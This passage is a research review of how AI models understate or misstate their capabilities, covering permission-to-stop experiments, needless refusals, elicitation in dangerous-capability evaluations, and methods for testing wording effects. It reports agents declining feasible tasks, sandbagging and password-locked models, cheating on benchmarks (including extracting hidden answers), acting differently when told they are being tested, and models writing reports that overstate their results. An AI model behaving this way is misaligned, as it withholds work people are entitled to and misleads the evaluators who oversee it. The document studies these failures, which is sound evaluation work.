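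With this instruction, GPT-4 declared 54.9 percent of the feasible tasks impossible. Without it, GPT-4 completed more of the feasible tasks (13.0 percent, up from 8.6 percent) but recognised fewer of the impossible ones (44.4 percent, down from 77.8 percent). The main results don't include the share of feasible tasks that GPT-4 declared impossible without the instruction, so it is unclear how much the instruction contributed to the 54.9 percent.

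That figure also makes underclaiming look more common than it was. GPT-4 was wrong every time it called a feasible task impossible, but it failed 87 percent of the feasible tasks even without the instruction, so for most of them it would have been right to say "I can't do this." The fall in completed tasks is a better measure. With the instruction, GPT-4's completion rate on feasible tasks fell by 4.4 percentage points, a third of its rate without it. The older GPT-3.5 showed no such fall, completing 6.4 percent of feasible tasks with the instruction and 6.1 percent without it.

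### Permission to stop in newer agents

Two experiments from 2026 repeat the comparison with much stronger models. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. They altered ordinary instructions to make no sense, such as asking the agent to save a file by clicking the delete button. The agents could always terminate, and the added prompt told them to check whether the instruction was feasible and to terminate if it was not.

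Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The researchers added an instruction to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if it was gone. They also measured how often agents given the same prompts fixed bugs that were still present.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the result without the added permission and the second is the result with it.

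| Model and kind of task | Correctly stopped or left the code alone | Completed feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, websites (2023) | 44.4% → 77.8% | 13.0% → 8.6% |
| GPT-5, single screen actions | 2.7% → 49.5% | 76.2% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single screen actions | 21.2% → 50.1% | 69.7% → 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug reports | 60.5% → 88.5% | 60.8% → 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug reports | 65.0% → 80.5% | 72.0% → 72.5% |

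The newer models stopped correctly far more often and lost little or nothing on feasible tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.5 points on screen actions, though some of that loss may come from misplaced clicks rather than needless stops. But these tests covered single actions, and an agent has more chances to give up during a long task.

Gloaguen and colleagues made 150 of the bug reports harder by applying an incorrect patch to the code, so the agents still had work to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no meaningful change in 70.7 percent of cases without permission to stop and in 81.3 percent with it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3 to 93.6 percent. The share of bugs they fixed fell by less than three points, which is within the margin of error, because they had fixed fewer than 9 percent to begin with. On the same bugs without the patch, both models succeeded about a quarter of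 the time. The patch seems to have misled them about the state of the code, so they failed to act more because they misjudged the bug than because they denied being able to fix it.

Another approach is to check feasibility before the agent starts. In *MEGA-GUI* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether instructions could be carried out on a screen. With the prompt that caused the fewest false rejections, it rejected 3.3 percent of 510 feasible instructions and 68.5 percent of 54 infeasible ones. In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), a newer model looked through files, windows and web pages before deciding. It refused 20 of 27 impossible computer tasks and none of the feasible ones. Looking for evidence may have helped, but the models and tasks also differed. The agent that then carried out the tasks could also declare failure, but it never did in about 9,100 calls.

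A tool for asking a person for help gives an agent another way to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents built on eight models such a tool and told them to use it for obstacles they couldn't remove. In about 1,600 runs, the obstacle was temporary and a retry would have cleared it. Only ten of these runs ended with a needless request for help, nine of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. With the tool, Terra's success rate on temporary obstacles fell from 70.1 to 63.7 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant. On tasks with no obstacle, the tool changed the models' success rates by less than four points.

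Most recent agents more often make the opposite mistake of carrying out tasks they should not. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that an agent should carry out one and decline the other or ask a question. The models were right on 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1 percent of those they should not. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks it should not have carried out, with 79.0 percent right compared with 76.5 percent. Two models with similar overall scores can therefore err in opposite directions, and a warning that makes one suitably careful could make the other give up too soon.

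Models often continue a task even when explicitly told to stop if a tool is missing. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed a necessary tool from each of 1,036 tasks and told nine models to reply only with "STOP" and the reason if a tool was missing. The models carried on in an average of 23.5 to 73.9 percent of cases, depending on the model.

Some of those cases may not be errors. The prompt's rules didn't allow models to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge, so a correct answer from memory counted as a failure to stop. The researchers checked 100 cases, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any required tool. They describe these answers as correct, but their counts of correct answers match their counts of all continued tasks, so it is unclear how many were correct. The study also doesn't report separately how often models stopped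 on tasks they could have completed.

### Why models deny abilities they have

Paturi and colleagues believe that models treat a narrow tool as a limit on their job. A model with a weather lookup would then treat itself as a weather service, much as a model in the role of a park assistant takes on the powers of park staff. This explanation fits well with Flash-Lite's reply that it could only provide weather information and with the success of the clarifying instruction.

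But the instruction is an imperfect test of the cause, because it both explains that tools don't limit the model and orders the model to answer instead of refusing. The order alone might reduce refusals, whatever causes them. A better test would give some models only the explanation and others only the order.

The results by subject are also mixed. The researchers note that models' scores fell most where the tool's function was closest to the question. For example, with a tool for definite integrals, the median model answered only 37 percent of questions about indefinite integrals. The question "How many metres are in one kilometre?" is at least as close to the function of a unit converter, yet the median in that subject was 91 percent, the highest of any subject. But a unit converter can answer that question, so a needless call would have done little harm.

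Another explanation is that models learn the denials in post-training, from stock phrases like those Šekrst counted and scripted refusals like those in Xu and colleagues' practice dialogues. From enough of these, a model could learn to respond with a denial whenever its tools don't cover a request. Scoring rules may also encourage denials. Paturi and colleagues point out that a widely used benchmark of tool use rewards models for declining to call an irrelevant tool, whether or not they could have answered directly. Training a model to do well on such tests, or on Cheng and colleagues' tasks, might teach it to deny knowledge it has.

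This would help explain why the effect differs so much between models. It is also compatible with the first explanation, because training could teach a model to read a tool list as a limit. None of these studies tested this directly. A direct test would require training two otherwise identical models, one with such refusals and one without, and then giving both the easy questions with the unnecessary tool.

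Lee proposed a related idea in the 2025 paper on "learned incapacity", which described a model that would analyse outside companies but not its own provider. The term comes from learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated bad experiences they couldn't control. Lee suggests that training which penalises answers on sensitive subjects can similarly lead a model to say it can't do things it can.

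Lee makes no claim about the cause because the paper covers only one conversation with one model. In the paper's formula, the tendency to refuse rises with "alignment pressure" and falls with competence, but these are labels for patterns in the conversation, not measured quantities, so the formula doesn't test the idea. Some of the denials may also have been partly true. One of the model's stock replies was "I cannot evaluate this without access to internal documents", which could be a fair answer to a question about a company's internal policies.

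Models' self-descriptions might also lag behind what they can do, but this can't explain the unnecessary-tool result. A self-description would be just as outdated without the tool, yet the models answered almost every question when they didn't have it. An outdated self-description is a more plausible explanation if a model denies having a feature that a developer added to the finished model, such as web browsing, image input or file access. None of the experiments above tested this by adding a feature and checking whether the model denied having it.

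Gloaguen and colleagues argue that agents follow the prompt's definition of success. To test this, they compared how often agents noticed that a bug was already fixed with how often they left the code alone. One prompt told agents to reproduce the bug and then fix it. Another told them to reproduce it but allowed them to change nothing if it was absent. According to an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5 percent of runs with the first prompt and 81.0 percent with the second. But it left the code alone in only 65.5 percent of runs with the first prompt and 80.5 percent with the second. Permission to stop changed what the agent did much more than what it noticed, so whether an agent stops can be a poor guide to whether it thinks there is anything left to do.

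## Whether wording effects undermine capability elicitation

An agent that gives up on a task it could finish scores below its actual ability. This is a nuisance on an ordinary benchmark, but it is more serious when evaluators are testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, because a false "I can't" could make a dangerous model look safe. How likely this is depends on how evaluators run their tests and what they accept as evidence.

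### How evaluators get models to do their best

A single answer to a plain prompt is a poor measure of the most a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to get better performance from a model. Evaluators can prompt the model to plan or to split the task into parts. They can give it a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They can also have it produce several answers and pick the best, place it in a scaffold (software that leads it through repeated steps), or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would have.

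AISI's checklist for researchers also includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, finding and fixing "egregious failures", and trying every prompting technique that might help. If a model denies that it can do something easy, that would presumably count as an egregious failure.

Giving models repeated attempts at a task is also standard. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes pass rates as the main statistics the institute reports from pre-release tests. The usual one is pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k separate attempts. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks at least once in five attempts, its pass@5 is 40 percent, even if most individual attempts failed.

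Evaluators sometimes also test a different version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, though Fable has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Most of the results come from the finished model, but Anthropic tested influence campaigns with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Similarly, for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a "railfree" version alongside the final one, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software (METR, 2026).

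Removing a model's safeguards addresses refusals based on permission, but it doesn't necessarily stop the model from saying it lacks a capability. A helpful-only model might write a phishing email on request and still say it can't open a file, if it learned that phrase from its training dialogues. Adding an unnecessary weather tool led models to deny that they could answer easy, harmless questions, so safeguards are an unlikely cause of those denials.

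### Whose statements count as evidence

Evaluators rely on statements about capability, but mostly statements by people. When METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, its main evidence was information from Anthropic and background knowledge about trends and earlier models. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities, and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. The model's answers to questions about its own ability were not among the main sources. Employees who fill in a questionnaire can also be influenced by its wording, and they have an interest in the result.

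People's statements also matter in trials where volunteers or experts work with a model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card on one such exercise. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. These are opinions about something that didn't happen, and question wording could affect them as it can in other surveys.

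A model's own words do count in one indirect way. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while it worked. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident in its measurements.

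A model's reasoning is better evidence than its answer to "can you?", because the model writes it during the attempt and a reviewer can compare it with what the model then does. But reasoning may be becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

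Anthropic also interviews its models about themselves, but to assess their welfare. In those interviews, Mythos 5.1 most often raised the concern of whether its self-reports were valid. It often noted that it might be answering positively only because it was trained to.

### Why wording may matter little

If evaluators score attempts, what a model claims beforehand has no direct effect on its score. A model gets credit for fixing a bug only if the fix works, regardless of what it predicted. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident, but this would not have changed any test results as long as the researchers ran every task. Most task prompts also just set the task, without asking whether the model can do it.

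When a disclaimer ends one run, repeated attempts offer some protection because the next run may go differently. Reading the transcripts offers more protection. AISI's researchers argue for doing so because a pass rate can't show how a model behaved, whether a software bug made a task unsolvable, or whether the evaluators put too little effort into elicitation. A disclaimer is one of the easiest failures to find in a transcript because the model writes it out explicitly.

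This is a good argument for short tasks with an automatic check, if the model has to attempt all of them. People who evaluate agents often can't require that, because a realistic agent decides when to stop.

### When a disclaimer ends the attempt

The effect of giving up on a score follows from a simple product:

measured success = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempted

If a model attempts only 60 of 100 tasks and solves 90 percent of those, it solves 54 tasks and scores 54 percent.

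It would be a mistake to conclude that the model's real ability is 90 percent. That depends on how it would have done on the 40 tasks it declined:

points lost = share of tasks declined × success rate the model would have had on them

| Success rate on the 40 declined tasks, had the model tried | Score if it had attempted everything | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 36 |
| 25% | 64% | 10 |
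| 0% | 54% | 0 |

In the last row, every disclaimer was true, so the score of 54 percent is correct. An evaluator who excluded the declined tasks and reported 54 out of 60, or 90 percent, would be right in the first row and 36 points too high in the last. In its older guide to testing autonomous systems, METR warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some of its failures as spurious.

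*WebArena* reports enough numbers to estimate roughly where a real model falls. With permission to stop, GPT-4 declared 54.9 percent of the feasible website tasks impossible and completed 8.6 percent, which is about 19 percent of those it did not declare impossible. If the declined tasks had been equally easy for it, its completion rate without the permission should have risen to about 19 percent, but it rose only to 13.0 percent. Spreading the extra 4.4 points over the declined tasks implies that GPT-4 would have completed about 8 percent of them.

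By this estimate, GPT-4's disclaimers were somewhat informative, because it gave up more often on tasks that were harder for it. The estimate is rough because GPT-4 may also have declined some feasible tasks without the permission. For Paturi and colleagues' easy questions, the loss was closer to that in the first row of the table, because the models had already shown they could answer nearly all of them.

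Repeated attempts can solve the problem only if the disclaimers vary from run to run. If the model in the example declined each task at random 40 percent of the time, it would have a 54 percent chance of solving any given task in a single run, and about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.46³) of solving it at least once in three runs. But if it declined the same 40 tasks every time, its score could never exceed 60 percent, however many runs there were. A disclaimer caused by the system prompt or the list of tools is more likely to recur, since every run starts with the same text. To find the tasks the model can do but consistently declines, evaluators would have to change the prompt, the tools or the model.

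Safeguards outside the model can reduce its score in a similar way. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, though the two share the same weights. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Evaluators can avoid that loss by testing Mythos, but they have no equivalent way to remove a model's habit of disclaiming.

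Pushing a model to attempt more also leads to more wrong answers. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. The additional correct answers are what matter for measuring how much a model knows, and a net score doesn't show them separately.

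The lower figure can still be the right one for some purposes. AISI notes that malicious users differ in how well they can write prompts and assess a model's output. A user who gives up when the model says "I can't" gets only the 54 percent, while a skilled user who can get past the disclaimer may get much closer to 90. An evaluator needs both figures to assess the danger from both kinds of user.

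### When a statement decides what gets tested

A model's statement can also distort an evaluation before testing begins, if evaluators use it to choose the tasks. Evaluators have to choose which tasks to run. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but couldn't set one. Setting a limit by testing alone would have required more hard tasks. Evaluators may be tempted to save time by asking a model which of several hundred possible tasks it can do. AISI's protocol doesn't suggest this, and it is more likely in informal testing than in an assessment before release.

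Suppose an evaluator has 200 possible tasks, of which the model can do 80. When asked about each task, the model says "yes" to 60 of the tasks it can do and 30 of those it can't. The evaluator tests only these 90 tasks and records 60 successes. Testing the 30 overclaims wastes some time but corrects them. The 20 underclaims remain uncorrected because the evaluator never tests those tasks, and so has no failed run or transcript to suggest that anything is missing.

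Wording that makes a model answer "no" more often does much more harm than wording that makes it answer "yes" more often, because missing a real ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. In Braun's English legal tasks, yes/no wording made "no" answers more common, though much of the change came from one unusual task. If the same happened with questions about ability, screening models by asking "can you?" would tend to miss real abilities.

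Asking the model for probabilities would avoid part of the problem. If the evaluator tests the 90 tasks with the highest forecasts, a wording that lowers every forecast equally doesn't change which tasks are tested.

Something similar may happen in trials with human participants, who decide what to try next partly from the model's answers. A participant who believes a false disclaimer will drop that line of work, and the trial will record less benefit than the model could have provided. The passages Mowshowitz quotes about the Mythos 5.2 exercise don't report this. They do mention that teams had "significant operational issues" with particular products and tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's capability, so results from such trials can evidently fall short for reasons other than ability.

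### Skills that models were trained to hide

Evaluators who see a model fail usually can't tell whether it lacks the skill or merely didn't show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) worked around this problem by using models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers could use the password to confirm that a model still had an ability, and check how much of it other methods recovered.

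Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task, often recovered the hidden ability from a few good demonstrations, even when these came from a restricted subject area. Without demonstrations, the researchers could reward the model for better answers, which also often worked, but less reliably.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods and built a model that was harder to unlock. They trained it with a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity a skill depends on. They then tried prompting, activation steering (altering a model's activations while it runs) and fine-tuning on both kinds of model.

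On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the real ability of both the password-locked and circuit-broken models, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's skill. Combining methods seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

Outside evaluators often can't access a model's weights. METR, for example, tested Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which usually only lets users send prompts and receive replies. Prompting may then be the main method available, and the programming result shows that failing to find the right prompt does not prove that a skill is absent.

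In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a related test of sandbagging, which means hiding ability during an evaluation. They found that evaluators could not reliably identify the models trained to underperform. Training on one correct demonstration restored those models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

These experiments are little evidence of how often ordinary models underclaim, because the researchers deliberately built in the hidden skill. A locked model's failure is also harder to detect, since it can give worse answers, as a weaker model would, with nothing in the transcript to show that it could do better. An ordinary false disclaimer is visible, and adding a few words to the prompt may be enough to prevent it, as the success of Paturi and colleagues' clarifying instruction suggests.

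A method that unlocks a deliberately hidden skill won't necessarily overcome an ordinary disclaimer. Fine-tuning might plausibly do both, since demonstrations of the task being attempted teach the model to attempt it too. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges that its models differ from elicitation failures that arise naturally.

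A gain after fine-tuning may also mean either that the model already had the skill or that the training taught it something new. New learning is a less likely explanation when the gain takes only a few demonstrations. If one worked example of a hard programming problem enables a model to solve many others, the model almost certainly had most of the skill already.

### Encouragement

Telling a model that it is capable, or that a task is possible, might raise its stated confidence, its success rate or both. If only its confidence rises, the model becomes more overconfident and the evaluator learns nothing about its ability. Experiments on encouragement therefore have to measure both confidence and success rate.

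The closest studies leave open whether encouragement changes confidence and success together. Paturi and colleagues' instruction raised average accuracy, and removing the permission to stop in *WebArena* raised GPT-4's success rate, but neither experiment measured confidence. Kale and Nadadur measured consistency, not success, with their challenge prompt. Szeider proposed the "confidence boost" test but did not run it.

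The attempt-rate calculation suggests that encouragement could raise scores by getting models to try tasks they would otherwise decline. A model that declines 40 percent of its tasks could gain up to 40 points by trying them, or 36 if it solves 90 percent of them, as it does with the rest. A model that already attempts everything can gain only if encouragement makes it work harder or choose a better method. Tests on tasks that models never decline could therefore find no benefit, even if encouragement helps a great deal with tasks they do decline.

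Short additions to a prompt can change how a model goes about a task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post based on a couple of days' work, describes adding one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they cover only one task. The line also gave the models no information about whether they could do the task.

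Cheating still affects what evaluators measure. METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reports that its measurement of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, and it believes prompts can influence how often cheating occurs. If a model cheats successfully in 34 percent of runs, its score can differ by 34 points depending on whether evaluators count those runs as successes or failures, compared with 7 points if it does so in 7 percent. Wording can therefore change a measured capability even when nobody asks the model what it can do.

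### When the model writes up its own results

Evaluators can ignore a model's claims only if they have some other way to check its work. Checking gets harder as tasks become more open-ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which the models' work included a written report. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access to invent a new method for post-training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had published too recently for either model to know about. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

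On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training considerably, and part of the gain came from breaking the task's rules. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' reports made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model), but its report mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements. Sol's report left them out. Both reports described the new methods in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew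 on.

Owen and Bye do not call this deliberate deception, since confusion or incoherent behaviour could also explain it. Either way, an evaluator who had read only the reports would have credited both models with an ability that neither had shown. Because these overclaims were about finished work, they could have distorted the measurement itself, unlike an overconfident forecast that evaluators check with a test.

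The experiment didn't vary the instructions, so it can't show whether a different request would have produced more honest reports. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that apparently knew the human method from its training data, got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method and did not mention the source. The tendency to exaggerate novelty seems to extend beyond this task. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

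Evidence on whether newer models report their work more honestly is mixed. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But peralice found that Fable 5.2, which at first seemed to have almost stopped cheating, sometimes described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders were wrong, and found the discrepancy only by looking at the code.

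## How to test a model's capability claims for wording effects

An evaluator can measure how much wording matters to a model's claims by running a split-ballot experiment with tasks in place of respondents. The evaluator needs the model's claims under each wording and the results of its attempts at the tasks. Attempts take much longer to collect than claims, since a single programming task can take hours. But if the model attempts the tasks separately from making the claims, the evaluator can compare one set of results with claims made under any number of wordings.

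### Setting up the test

Each task needs a result that a program or an answer key can check, such as the fix for a planted bug. Tasks that the model almost always or almost never completes are less useful, because wording probably matters most near the limit of a model's ability. Before asking the model any questions, the evaluator decides on the tools, the time limit and the definition of success. One reasonable rule is that the model can do a task if it succeeds in at least three of five runs.

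The evaluator then writes a positive, a negative and a balanced version of the question.

| Version | Example | Answer that counts as a capability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "Would you find the bug in this program?" | "Yes" |
| Negative | "Would you miss the bug in this program?" | "No" |
| Balanced | "Would you find the bug in this program or miss it?" | "Find it" |

Asking "Would you find...?" avoids the several meanings of "can you", and asking "Would you miss...?" for the negative version avoids a "not" that the model might mishandle. Comparing answers to the two versions shows whether the model leans towards "yes" or "no", similar to agreement bias in questionnaires. Each version also needs several wordings.

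A computer randomly assigns each task to one version, and the model answers each question in a new conversation because earlier questions can greatly change its answers. The example analysis in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also assumes one response per independent session. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) tested 18 pairs of questions on one small model, Qwen3-4B. In two pairs, asking a question second instead of first changed the probability of a "yes" by more than 90 percentage points.

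The evaluator also has to decide whether the model may reason before it answers. With enough reasoning, the model could solve the task first and report the result, so its answer would no longer be a claim made before attempting the task.

The model attempts the tasks in separate conversations from those that collected its claims, with a prompt that sets the task and doesn't mention ability. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* found that requesting a self-report in the same prompt can lower accuracy. The model should attempt every task, including those it said it would fail, so that the evaluator can detect claims that understate its ability. The grader should not see the claims.

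### A worked example

In a hypothetical test with 400 debugging tasks, an evaluator asks the positive version of the question about a random 200 and the balanced version about the other 200. The model claims it would find the bug in 140 tasks (70 percent) when asked the positive version and in 100 tasks (50 percent) when asked the balanced one, a difference of 20 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary if the evaluator drew new tasks and repeated the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas for evaluations of language models. For two separate groups of yes/no answers:

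standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tasks the model says it can do in each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks in each group. In the example, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. The 95 percent interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 10.6 to 29.4 points. This interval excludes zero, so chance differences between the two groups of tasks are a poor explanation for the gap.

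This calculation uses an approximation that works best with many tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the approximation usually makes intervals much too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. In this example, Newcombe's method, which works better with small samples, gives a similar interval of 10.4 to 29.1 points. The choice of method would matter more with 20 tasks in each group.

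#### Comparing the claims with the results

The difference between the versions doesn't show which one produces more accurate claims. Suppose the model then attempts all 400 tasks and succeeds on 120 in each group, or 60 percent. The claim rate is 10 percentage points too high with the positive version and 10 points too low with the balanced one. The two rates average exactly 60 percent, so asking both ways might seem to cancel out the wording effect.

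| | Positive version | Balanced version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 95 | 75 | 170 |
| Overclaims | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Underclaims | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| True disclaimers | 35 | 55 | 90 |
| Total tasks | 200 | 200 | 400 |

In these results, the model is wrong about 140 of the 400 tasks, or 35 percent. The average looks perfect only because equal numbers of overclaims and underclaims cancel out. An evaluator could use the average to estimate how many of the tasks the model can do, but not to choose which ones to give it. The two versions are equally accurate, with 70 errors each, despite the 20-point difference in claims. If the model gave its forecasts as probabilities, the evaluator would instead check calibration and discrimination under each wording.

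Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each in several wordings with the same meaning. The models' overall accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, using GPT-3.5's most common result across the wordings instead of its result for the original wording changed accuracy by only half a point, but it changed the result for 16.5 percent of the questions. The models are old and the questions weren't about ability, but changes in opposite directions would also cancel out in an average of capability claims.

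### How models differ from survey respondents

Unlike a survey respondent, a model can answer both versions without remembering the first, so the evaluator can compare the answers task by task.

Suppose the model answers both versions for 200 tasks. It claims success on 90 tasks under both, on 50 only under the positive version and on 10 only under the balanced one. The totals are again 140 and 100. For paired yes/no answers, Miller's formula comes to approximately:

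standard error = √((share of tasks with a changed answer − difference²) / number of tasks)

The answer changed on 60 tasks, or 30 percent, so the standard error is √((0.30 − 0.04)/200) = 0.036, or 3.6 points. The interval narrows to 12.9–27.1 points. A split ballot would need about 350 tasks per version to be as precise. Pairing helps because a hard task tends to lower the claim rate under both versions, which cancels out much of the variation between tasks. Pairing also reveals the ten tasks on which the wording seems to have had the opposite effect, which a split ballot can't do.

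With three or more wordings of a question, the evaluator can use a repeated-measures analysis, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes for comparing models. With only two, this analysis is equivalent to Miller's paired test. Adding wordings increases the number of comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. The software library *evalci* (2026) adjusts for this across every pair of models tested, not just the pairs a researcher reports, and the same principle applies to pairs of wordings.

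#### Repeated answers are not extra respondents

If a model gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, the repeats add no information. In the split-ballot example, asking each question ten times would then leave the standard error at 4.8 points. An evaluator who treated the 2,000 answers to each version as independent would calculate 1.5 points instead, which is too low.

Models can give the same output each time a request is repeated. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) sent each of 276 requests to small models three times in one run, and all three outputs were identical every time. They had set the models to choose the most probable next token, which makes repetition more likely. Kang instead read the answers' probabilities directly. For 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the measured probabilities for one answer were above 99 percent, so repeated sampling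 would rarely have produced the other answer.

Miller recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from those averages. Repeating questions still helps when the answers vary. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times halves it. More repetition can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

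Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Ten bugs from the same program, for example, may all be easy or all be hard. When Miller accounted for a reading test having several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Why one paraphrase is too few

A standard error calculated over tasks describes how much the result might change with other tasks, but not with another positive wording, such as "Do you expect to find the bug in this program?" To draw a conclusion about positive questions in general, an evaluator needs a sample of them.

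Dutta and colleagues' study shows how much individual wordings can differ in their effect. They tested whether models abandon a correct factual answer under pressure from the user. Two authors each wrote six message templates pressing a false answer, and they fixed all twelve before seeing any responses. They then compared the twelve with a standard contradiction on the same 100 questions with three small models. For each model, the analysis included only questions it had already answered correctly in two wordings.

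| Model | Questions analysed | Average change from the standard message | Standard deviation across templates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13.2 points | 10.1 | −22.2 to +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22.3 points | 8.1 | −35.1 to −8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 23 | −29.0 points | 13.0 | −43.5 to −4.3 |

The changes are in the share of questions where the model adopted the false answer. Two researchers who each tested Qwen with one template could have reported rates 30 percentage points apart. The standard message was also unusually effective at getting models to adopt the false answer. For Llama and DeepSeek, all twelve templates produced lower rates than the standard message did. If each template were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, all twelve would change it in the same direction only about once in 2,000 tries. This calculation uses the twelve templates as the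 sample, not the hundreds of answers.

The study measured factual answers, so the spread for capability claims could be larger or smaller. With so few questions, a single changed answer moves a rate by 3 to 4 points, and part of the spread probably comes from how particular questions combined with particular templates. Random variation between runs looks too small to explain the spread, since rates varied by only 1.7 to 3.0 points across five random seeds in a separate check of 50 questions.

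#### Including the wordings in the calculation

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that adding tasks doesn't reduce the error due to the choice of wording. For a comparison of two versions, a simplified form of the calculation is:

standard error = √(task error² + 2s²/k)

Task error is the earlier standard error, s is the standard deviation between wordings of the same version, and k is the number of wordings per version. Suppose s is 8 points, about the smallest spread in the table above. With one wording per version, the standard error in the worked example rises from 4.8 to 12.3 points, and the interval runs from −4 to 44 points. The evaluator could then conclude only that these two wordings differ, not that positive and balanced questions differ in general.

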